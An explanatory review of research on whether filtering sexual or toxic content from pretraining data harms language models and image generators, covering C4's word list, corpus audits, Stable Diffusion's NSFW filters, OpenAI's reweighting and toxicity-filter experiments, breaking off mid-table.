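# Does filtering sexual or toxic content from pretraining data degrade model capabilities?

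## What training-data filters remove

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a generative AI model. A language model is trained on trillions of words of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. An image generator is trained on a very large set of pictures and their captions. Most of this material comes from the open web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored snapshots of websites since 2007. The web contains pornography, abuse and threats, and developers often remove some of this material before training, hoping the model will then produce less of it. They can also shape a model's behaviour later, in post-training, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Filtering happens earlier, so the model is never trained on the removed material. Whether this makes the model worse at other things depends first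 on what the filter removes.

### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a word list, which removes any page that contains a listed word. It takes almost no compute to run and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores context, so it treats the word "sex" the same way in a pornographic story and in a leaflet on contraception.

A blocklist of web addresses removes every page from a listed site without examining the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, which its builders combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. They had first checked commonly used blocklists and found many false positives (harmless items that a filter removes), including popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

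A classifier is a small model trained on examples that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable. It scores each new item for harmfulness, and the developer removes items that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches a larger share of the unwanted items (higher recall) but usually also removes more acceptable ones (false positives). RefinedWeb avoided classifiers for this purpose out of concern that they would add new biases to the data.

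Filtering can harm a model in three ways. First, the model may lose knowledge of the removed subject, even if the filter is perfect. For example, a model that has seen few insults may be poor at recognising one. Second, the filter may remove harmless material by mistake, which a better filter would reduce. Third, the model may have less to learn from. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining usually makes only one pass or a few passes over the data, so heavy filtering can leave too little for a general-purpose model. Collecting more data can make up that shortfall, as long as more is available.

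When explicit images are rare, even an accurate filter can remove more non-explicit images than explicit ones. For example, if a developer has 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are explicit, a filter that catches 99% of the explicit images and wrongly flags 4% of the rest would remove 990 explicit images and 3,960 others.

| Invented example | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
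| Harmless images | 99,000 | 3,960 | 95,040 |
| All images | 100,000 | 4,950 | 95,050 |

Of the images the filter removed, 80% were harmless, even though it caught nearly all the explicit images and wrongly removed only 4% of the harmless ones. This happened because harmless images outnumber explicit ones by 99 to 1. If the filter wrongly removed only 2% of harmless images, they would still make up two thirds of everything removed.

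The errors will also fall unevenly, because a nudity classifier mostly makes mistakes on pictures of people. If all 3,960 errors fall on 20,000 harmless photographs of people, that group loses about a fifth of its images, while the whole set loses 5%. A developer who checks only the total would underestimate the filter's effect on photographs of people.

### The "bad words" list in C4

The best-documented real case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web text from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Developers used it to train the language model T5. One of its cleaning rules deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared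 versions of the corpus with and without this rule.

The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%, but it cut the number of tokens (words and other small units of text) by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed. This is to be expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a document, and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

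The rule also deleted text it was not meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care. The 31% figure is rough because the clustering was automatic, and the remaining 69% was not all harmless, because some clusters consisted of hate speech.

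The list also removed documents in some dialects of English at much higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets. The list removed 42% of the documents that this model classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus. A model built from tweets may well misclassify some web pages, but the gap between 42% and 6.2% is hard to explain by such errors alone.

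Of all mentions of identity, those of sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", but also "heterosexual") were the most likely to get a document deleted, well ahead of mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were sexual or offensive, the kind of content the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

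T5's English vocabulary comes from the filtered text, which no longer contained the words on the list, so the model receives the word "sex" as two fragments, "s" and "ex".

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) object to the same list on different grounds. Its roughly 400 entries are overwhelmingly sexual, with a handful of racial slurs and white-supremacist terms. Some of the sexual words, such as "twink", are everyday vocabulary in online spaces that LGBTQ people have built for themselves, so filtering on them removes text from those spaces. The filter also removes text in which people use slurs they have reclaimed. Bender and colleagues argue that removing what a group writes about itself deprives the training data of text that uses these slurs inoffensively or describes the group positively.

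A serious counterargument is that leaving the text in harms the same groups. Bender and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for this, citing findings that GPT-3, trained largely on Common Crawl text, could produce highly toxic sentences from harmless prompts, and that the earlier model BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. So they object to crude deletion after collection, and would rather have developers choose deliberately what to include and collect no more than they can document. Dodge and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion, advising against using word lists to filter web text at all.

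Word lists also miss a lot. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that in C4 after filtering, a lexicon of offensive terms flagged 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. The classifier's figure is probably too high, since one flagged sentence was enough to mark a whole document, but text can be insulting or suggestive without containing a listed word.

### Later audits

C4 dates from 2019, and newer filters may have fixed these faults. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to contain less detail about filtering than those from a few years earlier. In the report on Google's Gemma, for instance, there are only a few generic lines about it. They then ran seven filters from the literature on samples of an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and tracked which named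 people the filters removed, matching the names to a database of 10.8 million people with recorded gender and origin.

The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. For women and men of post-colonial origin, the figures were 3% and 1.6%. The three toxicity classifiers tested removed less than 1% for every group, but two of them also removed mentions of women at a higher rate. The one developed for the Dolma corpus removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of the mentions of Western men. Part of the gap comes from filters removing sexual content as intended, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Other matches are harder to justify, such as the phrase "married to", which was among the five most common matches for a second word list, drawn from a hate-speech database.

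The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Quality filters, which keep text that resembles Wikipedia or other approved sources, can't replace filters for harmful content. The Wikipedia-based filter discarded 15% of all sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that the other filters had flagged.

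Much of the trouble with filters comes from treating text about a harm as harmful. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore label web pages as "safe", "topical" (about a harm, such as a clinical guide to eating disorders) or "toxic" (harmful, such as a page that promotes eating disorders). They had a language model label three million pages, a million from each of three sources.

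| Source | Toxic pages | of which sexual | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

*Percentages are shares of all pages, from Mendu and colleagues.*

Topical pages outnumber toxic ones in both filtered corpora, by more than three to one in C4. A filter that cannot tell them apart would therefore risk removing far more harmless pages than harmful ones. Topical pages make up a larger share of C4 than of raw Common Crawl, but this does not show that the word list spared them. Other cleaning rules removed many shopping pages, which raised the share of every other kind of page.

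Mendu and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, on 491 pages that human experts had labelled. Four in five of the pages it flagged were toxic, but it found only 51% of the toxic pages. Their own labelling method did better, with 87% of the pages it flagged being toxic and 79% of the toxic pages found. It still made mistakes on news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them.

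In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CommonPool, a public pool of 12.8 billion captioned images that its builders had already filtered for nudity and sexual content. They looked mainly at the next step, which uses OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image and keeps only the best-scoring 30%. This step isn't designed to remove sexual or abusive content, but it removed captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" at much higher rates than captions with other identity words, and it favoured Western languages and websites. Among pictures of a single face, software classed 42% more as male than as female before the step, and 64% more after it.

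Ordinary quality control may therefore cause some of what critics blame on safety filters. Hong and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since pictures of one group may come from sites with worse captions.

The same audit found that the NSFW filter had missed some sexually explicit content. In a subset of 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues read the captions that came from sites in a commercial NSFW category and found 211 that were sexually explicit, which scales up to between 6.3 and 7.2 million in the full pool. The audit could not count the harmless images that the filter had wrongly removed, because the pool contains only pairs that passed the filter. OpenAI did count the captions that filtering removed from one of its own image sets.

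These studies count deletions but don't measure how the deletions affect a model. Dodge and colleagues expect the removals to make models do badly on text by and about minorities. That is plausible, but a corpus can lose 42% of its documents in a dialect and still have enough for a model to learn it, or it may have had too few before filtering. Both Stranisci and Hardmeier and Mendu and colleagues leave the effect on models to future work. Measuring it requires training models that differ only in their data, as Shayne Longpre and colleagues did for toxic text. Builders of open corpora also do this on a small scale when they choose their filters.

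### What the builders of open corpora chose

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe a three-trillion-token English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. To filter its web pages, they trained two classifiers on a public set of labelled comments, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW", and removed single sentences instead of whole pages. They compared two score thresholds. The strict one, 0.0004, was meant to catch even slightly toxic text and removed 29.1–34.9% of the material. The lenient one, 0.4, removed 5.5–7.3%. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on up to 150 billion tokens and tested them on eight sets of questions about subjects such as common sense and science.

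The models generally scored better with the strict filter. Removing about a third of the text did not harm their performance on these tests and seems to have improved it.

This is good evidence that heavy filtering doesn't have to make a model less capable, but it has limits. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having less data after filtering. None of the tests covered recognising insults or answering questions about sexual health, where lost knowledge would show. Soldaini and colleagues also warn that choices tested at this size may not carry over to larger models.

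Dolma (Soldaini et al., 2024) used a lenient threshold for its toxicity filter because a stricter one would have left too few tokens. The quality, toxicity and duplicate filters overlapped very little, so together they removed more text than expected. For later versions, the paper plans to start with more raw text and filter it more strictly. Filtering was already stricter for Reddit, where the dataset excluded 26,123 subreddits that were banned or carried sexual material.

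FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from Hugging Face, takes a lighter approach. Penedo and colleagues removed adult content with a blocklist of web addresses, as RefinedWeb had done. Mendu and colleagues describe FineWeb as filtered by keyword, which does not match this account. Test models scored higher after the first round of cleaning, but that round also included a language filter and several quality rules, so the blocklist's contribution is unknown. In the table above, FineWeb has well under half of Common Crawl's share of toxic sexual pages but nearly the same share of toxic pages overall, which fits a filter aimed at pornographic sites. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the corpus beyond English, keeps the blocklist.

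Penedo and colleagues report that the second version of RedPajama, a corpus from the company Together, contains 84 unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots, with labels showing how each document scores under the rules of C4, RefinedWeb and other corpora. Anyone can set a threshold or study what a given rule would have deleted. Soldaini and colleagues object that this puts the whole burden of filtering on the model developer, and developers do not always use the freedom to try something new. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes how the builders of a multilingual model filtered RedPajama with the ready-made scores. They applied the C4 rules, including the removal of documents that contain toxic words, which Dodge and colleagues had advised against four years earlier.

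The open Marin project relies even less on deletion. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains how the project combined 152 existing datasets. The pipeline removes duplicates and leaked test answers, then sorts the remaining documents into 200 groups by 40 topics and five levels of quality. The team trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures to work out how often each group should appear in a large model's training data. Low-quality text can stay in, in smaller amounts, because much of the text a model processes in use will also be messy. Held's summary of the steps lists no separate filter for sexual or toxic text. However, most of the tokens come from a few large datasets by organisations such as the Allen Institute and Hugging Face, so Marin also lacks whatever those organisations had already filtered out.

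## Image generators trained without sexual images

The best-known dispute over how much filtering harms a model concerns Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that anyone can download and modify. Stability AI released it in November 2022 after filtering sexual images out of the training data, and users soon complained that it drew people badly.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures that the non-profit LAION had gathered from the web. LAION also supplied a classifier that gives each picture a "punsafe" score, an estimate of the probability that the picture is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the cut-off for version 2.0 as 0.1, with the comment "conservative". This cut-off would remove a beach photograph that scored 0.15, even though the classifier estimated only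 a 15% chance that it was unsafe.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, defended the filter as a way to prevent child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. A model that can generate both can combine them, and a company can't control how people use a model that runs on their own computers. Mostaque added that users who wanted sexual content could fine-tune the model on it.

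Within weeks, Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", but it gave no figures. As a rough guide to scale, *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found that a slightly looser cut-off of 0.2 kept over 90% of LAION-Pop, a small selection from LAION-5B. The loss was probably larger among pictures of people.

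The remedy, version 2.1, came out on 7 December. Stability AI trained the finished 2.0 model further on the same collection with the cut-off raised to 0.98, which removes only pictures that the classifier is almost certain are unsafe. The standard model had trained for 1.4 million steps (updates, each on a batch of pictures) under the strict filter, and it trained for 220,000 more under the loose one. A higher-resolution model trained for 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, and attributed the improvement to a filter with fewer false positives.

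The company knew its own data, so its account deserves some weight, but the filter wasn't the only thing that changed. Version 2.0 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP with LAION's OpenCLIP as the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. Version 2.1 had more training as well as a looser filter, and the extra training alone might have improved its figures.

Users also found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular fantasy artist, no longer worked, probably because of the new encoder. Some suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the data, but Mostaque denied it. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports that he told The Verge the change came from the way the model encodes data. OpenAI's encoder was trained on many pictures of artists' work and celebrities, and LAION's was trained on fewer.

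Version 2.1 kept the new encoder, so if the encoder had caused both problems, both should have remained. O'Connor (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, gave versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 the same prompts and settings. Version 2.1 drew a recognisable Robert Downey Jr. where 2.0 had failed, but it still could not imitate Rutkowski as well as 1.5 did. This fits the view that the filter or the shorter training hurt pictures of people, while the encoder hurt artists' styles.

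O'Connor calls these comparisons "not rigorous", and a good likeness of one actor isn't a test of anatomy. But version 2.0 also did worse than 1.5 on another of his prompts, "infinity pool", which has no people in it, and it improved a great deal when he added a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid. So some of the disappointment with 2.0 had nothing to do with images of people missing from the training data, and users had to learn a new way of prompting.

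Even if the filter was to blame, there are two explanations for how it harmed the model. Stability AI says the filter removed too many harmless pictures of people. Many users think a model, like an art student, needs to see naked bodies to draw clothed ones properly. Moving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 doesn't show which explanation is right, because it restores both harmless pictures, such as beach photographs, and probably a fair number of nudes.

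No published study seems to compare the anatomy in images from version 2.0 with that in images from the versions before and after it. The closest is *BodyMetric* (Andreou, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), which used expert ratings of some 30,000 generated images to train a model that scores how realistic a body looks. It then scored five image generators on 100 prompts describing difficult poses, with 20 images per prompt.

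| Model | Body realism (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | −0.45 |
| SDXL Turbo | −0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.25 |
| Würstchen | 0.69 |
| SDXL | 0.92 |

*Scores from Andreou and colleagues.*

Version 2.1 drew somewhat better bodies than 1.4, which predates the filter, even though most of 2.1's training used the strict cut-off. Any harm from the filter was therefore either small or mostly repaired by 2.1. However, the scoring model is imprecise. It agreed with the experts on only 61% of test pairs, compared with 50% for a general-purpose preference score.

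The filter didn't fully work either. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested several safety methods on 4,703 images from prompts that tend to elicit unsafe pictures, and found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Users made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes a forum full of images of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. Women lying on grass came out especially badly. Users again blamed the removal of adult images, but the reporter could not confirm this, and Stability AI did not answer a request for comment.

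*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper on the model family, lists three steps the company took to clean its training data: removing explicit images, images with a low aesthetic score, and near-duplicates. The aesthetic filter could also make some poses rare, for instance if casual snapshots of people lying on a lawn get low scores. The model's size is another possible cause. Medium has 2 billion parameters, according to Techzine, while the largest model in the paper has 8 billion.

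Stability AI's *License Update* of July 2024 attributed the failures mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". This fits the users' diagnosis, since a nudity filter may well remove many pictures of people lying down, but it is equally possible that other cleaning steps removed them or that such pictures were scarce on the web to begin with. Unlike in 2022, the company did not name the filter as the cause.

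Stability AI announced the next version, 3.5, in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* noted. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* lists changes to the architecture and training method, but none to the NSFW filter. If the filter stayed the same, the improvement is evidence against the users' diagnosis.

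That improvement was smaller than the announcement picture suggests. For *MagicMirror* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues had people check about 340,000 generated images for visible faults. Abnormal human anatomy was the most common. They found faults in 60.4% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 and 58.5% of those from version 3.5, compared with 37.0% for the best model they tested, FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. These rates cover every kind of fault, so they are only a rough guide to how well the models draw bodies. In a much smaller test, *IMAGINE-E* (2025) rates FLUX.1 best at human bodies. Stable Diffusion 3 got hands and feet wrong in that test but drew a woman in the correct pose.

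A filtered model that draws people well would be strong evidence against the claim that models need to train on nudity to do so. FLUX.1 is an obvious candidate, but the comparison depends on how its maker filtered the data, and *Haste Makes Waste?* points out that developers usually disclose little about their filtering. SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, may be a better candidate. Justin Maier, who runs the model-sharing site Civitai, told a reporter that SDXL had become worse at bodies because the company had filtered out adult content. Yet SDXL came first in the BodyMetric comparison, well ahead of the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the company did filter the data, Maier is probably wrong about the effect, although SDXL is a newer design and might have done even better without a filter.

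Newer models also provide indirect evidence. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, gave the same prompts to 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of images that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe rose by about six percentage points a year, but the share showing nudity stayed flat. They think this is consistent with developers filtering sexual content in particular. If so, image generators improved a great deal while such filters were common.

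### OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI had already run a cleaner comparison while preparing DALL·E 2, the image generator it introduced in 2022. It trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on a version without the images that classifiers had flagged as sexual or graphically violent. OpenAI reports that the filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, but also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly images of men, and the filtered one did so almost exclusively.

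The filters removed roughly 5% of the images, most of which did not violate OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI compared the captions before and after filtering and found that the frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the drop was larger for "woman" because the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often and because the classifiers may be biased.

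OpenAI's correction was to make some of the remaining images count for more. It trained another classifier to look at an image and guess whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each. Images of a kind that the filter often removed are more common in the unfiltered set, so the classifier leans towards "unfiltered" when it sees one. Each image's weight in training is then

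weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image is from the unfiltered set, the probability that it is from the filtered set is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Training then multiplies the model's error on that image by 4.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two thirds cats and one third dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered one, so an ideal classifier would give a dog picture a probability of 0.6, and the formula would give it a weight of 1.5. A cat picture would get a weight of 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

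OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories, such as pictures of women. A very accurate classifier might instead have learned the exact rule that the filter uses. After weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values, and a filtered model fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

The method can restore the proportion of women by repeating the pictures that survived the filter, but it cannot bring back the variety of poses and settings that the filter removed. If a filter deletes every picture of some kind, the method cannot restore that kind, because none are left to weight.

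OpenAI published no comparison of image quality between the two GLIDE models. It did compare models trained with and without near-duplicate images, whose removal cut the dataset by almost a quarter. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set. This makes deduplication a less likely cause of Stable Diffusion 3's failures, and suggests that the kind of data removed can matter more than the amount.

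OpenAI chose high recall for its filters, knowing that they would also remove many harmless images. It reasoned that a developer can always fine-tune a model later to teach it something new, while making it forget what it has learned is much harder. Mostaque defended Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the same argument. The argument is good as long as someone does the fine-tuning, which Stability AI had to do within weeks.

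For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI could loosen the filters partly because people use DALL·E 3 through its own service, where it can refuse prompts and check each image before showing it. A company that releases its model for download can't rely on such checks, since users can remove them.

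### Identical models with different shares of unsafe images

In the main experiment in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator several times, changing only the training images. They started with 7.94 million images, of which a safety classifier had flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. One training set excluded the flagged images, and others included extra copies of them. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

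| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images in output | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |

*Figures from Friedrich and colleagues. FID measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs.*

Filtering therefore reduced unsafe output only when users asked for it. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images. Unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe images in the training set rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a training set of one million, compared with 20.6% in the full set.

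"Unsafe" here covers nine categories, including weapons, violence and self-harm. The training data most consistently affected how much sexual content and nudity the models produced. Nudity appeared in 2.7% of outputs from the model trained on no flagged images and 5.1% of outputs from the model trained on the most.

Removing every flagged image still left 16.6% of the output unsafe. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with only the images that four classifiers all judged safe. The rate fell only to 13.6%. For a model trained on filtered real photographs, instead of the mostly AI-generated images in the main experiment, the rate was 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to disregard unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can assemble unsafe pictures from harmless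 parts. For example, a model that has seen skin, swimwear and bedrooms may be able to produce something like pornography without having seen any.

Later training also reduced the benefit of filtering. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe pictures raised the fully filtered model's unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%. The least filtered model's unsafe output also rose, to 32.2%, so the fully filtered model was still safer.

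The paper measured image quality as well as safety and found no loss of quality. FID hardly changed, and neither did CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, or ImageReward, which predicts which images people would prefer. This is the best evidence so far that removing unsafe images need not make an image generator worse overall.

The study by Friedrich and colleagues doesn't settle whether filtering out sexual images makes generated bodies less realistic. None of its three scores is designed to detect bad anatomy, and in examples that Andreou and colleagues selected, ImageReward repeatedly gave the higher score to the picture with the less realistic body. The filter was also much less strict than the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0, removing only 1.2% of the images. Most of the training images came from FLUX and Midjourney, so the new models could learn anatomy indirectly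 from generators that may have been trained on many nude images. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models and the images they produced, so other researchers could score the bodies directly.

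## Language models trained with and without toxic text

Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of overall quality in image generators trained without unsafe pictures. Language models trained without toxic text do seem to lose some capability, though usually not much. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data.

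### What a toxicity filter costs

For the filtering experiments, Longpre and colleagues used C4, this time without its word list, and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include books, research papers and code. They scored each document with Perspective API, which estimates how likely a text is to be toxic (profane, explicit, insulting or threatening) on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents (scores below 0.06).

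The researchers tested each model on toxic generation, toxicity identification and question answering. For toxic generation, they gave each model the openings of texts, sampled 25 continuations of each opening and scored them with Perspective API. For toxicity identification, which content moderation requires, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing it. For question answering, they fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and tested it on a wide range of others.

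| Training data | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Unfiltered C4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

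*Average change in per cent relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4, from Longpre and colleagues. For toxic generation, lower is better.*

Filtering reduced toxic output. The model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 41.8% of the non-toxic openings, compared with 19.8% for the model trained with the strictest filter.

However, filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, and the size of the loss varied widely between tests. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the strictest filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2 (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples before these tests, so fine-tuning did not fully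 make up for the text removed from pretraining.

C4's word list did worse than the classifier. The word list removed 21% of the data and cut toxic generation by 25.6%, while the classifier at a threshold of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%.

The fall in question-answering performance is harder to explain, because the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that the models had less data. All the models trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens by the paper's settings, so those with smaller datasets trained on the same text more often.

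The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. A quality filter based on Wikipedia and books raised the question-answering average by 1.2% while keeping 73% of C4, and by 0.7% while keeping 46%. However, removing low-quality text may help a model enough to offset the harm from training on less. A model trained on a random 61% of C4 would be a better comparison.

Experiments on the Pile also suggest that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount. Removing all the code and mathematics, 19% of the data, lowered the average score by only 0.1%. Removing the books, 7% of the data, lowered it by 2.7%, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. Books were the most profane, sexual and toxic source in the Pile, and among the highest in quality. In both collections, highly toxic documents scored better on quality than the least toxic ones, and in C4 they were 2.5 times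 as long as average. A toxicity filter may therefore remove a lot of long, well-written text along with the abuse.

This might help to explain why scores generally rose under Dolma's strict filter, which removed single sentences and kept the rest of each document.

The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues found it too expensive to repeat their training runs. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on one of the identification tests. However, the two sets have almost the same average across the four identification tests, and the losses grow steadily as the filter becomes stricter. The Pile results show the same trade-off. With 60% of the data kept, toxic generation fell by 31.1% and identification by 2.7%. The researchers used Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output,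 so the fall in toxic generation may partly reflect how that classifier defines toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxic text and rely on later methods to stop them from producing it.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text to the training data. They argue that a model's toxicity should be judged after developers have tried to correct it, because few people use a model straight out of pretraining. They suspected that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity would be easier to correct.

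The argument depends on how a language model stores concepts, or features. A common theory is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space of numbers. A model has more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and some features overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

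where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for medical vocabulary are 60 degrees apart. Their overlap is then 0.5, and pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it half a step away from medical vocabulary.

A small experiment tested how training data affects entanglement, using a toy model with only four internal dimensions. The model was trained on 12 distinct sequences from three simple random processes. When one process supplied little of the data, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As it supplied more, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on filtered text will have an entangled toxicity direction, and suppressing that direction will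 damage other abilities.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations detected toxicity about one percentage point better on average in the version with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The improvement was clearest in the parts of the model where the classifiers already worked best.

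The study's main correction method is inference-time intervention. It finds the attention heads (small components of the model) whose activations best separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations of the top 30 heads in the harmless direction while the model writes. A stronger shift makes the output less toxic but also disturbs the model more.

A 4chan share of 10% worked best with this method.

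| Model | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, weak shift | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan, medium shift | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan, strong shift | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
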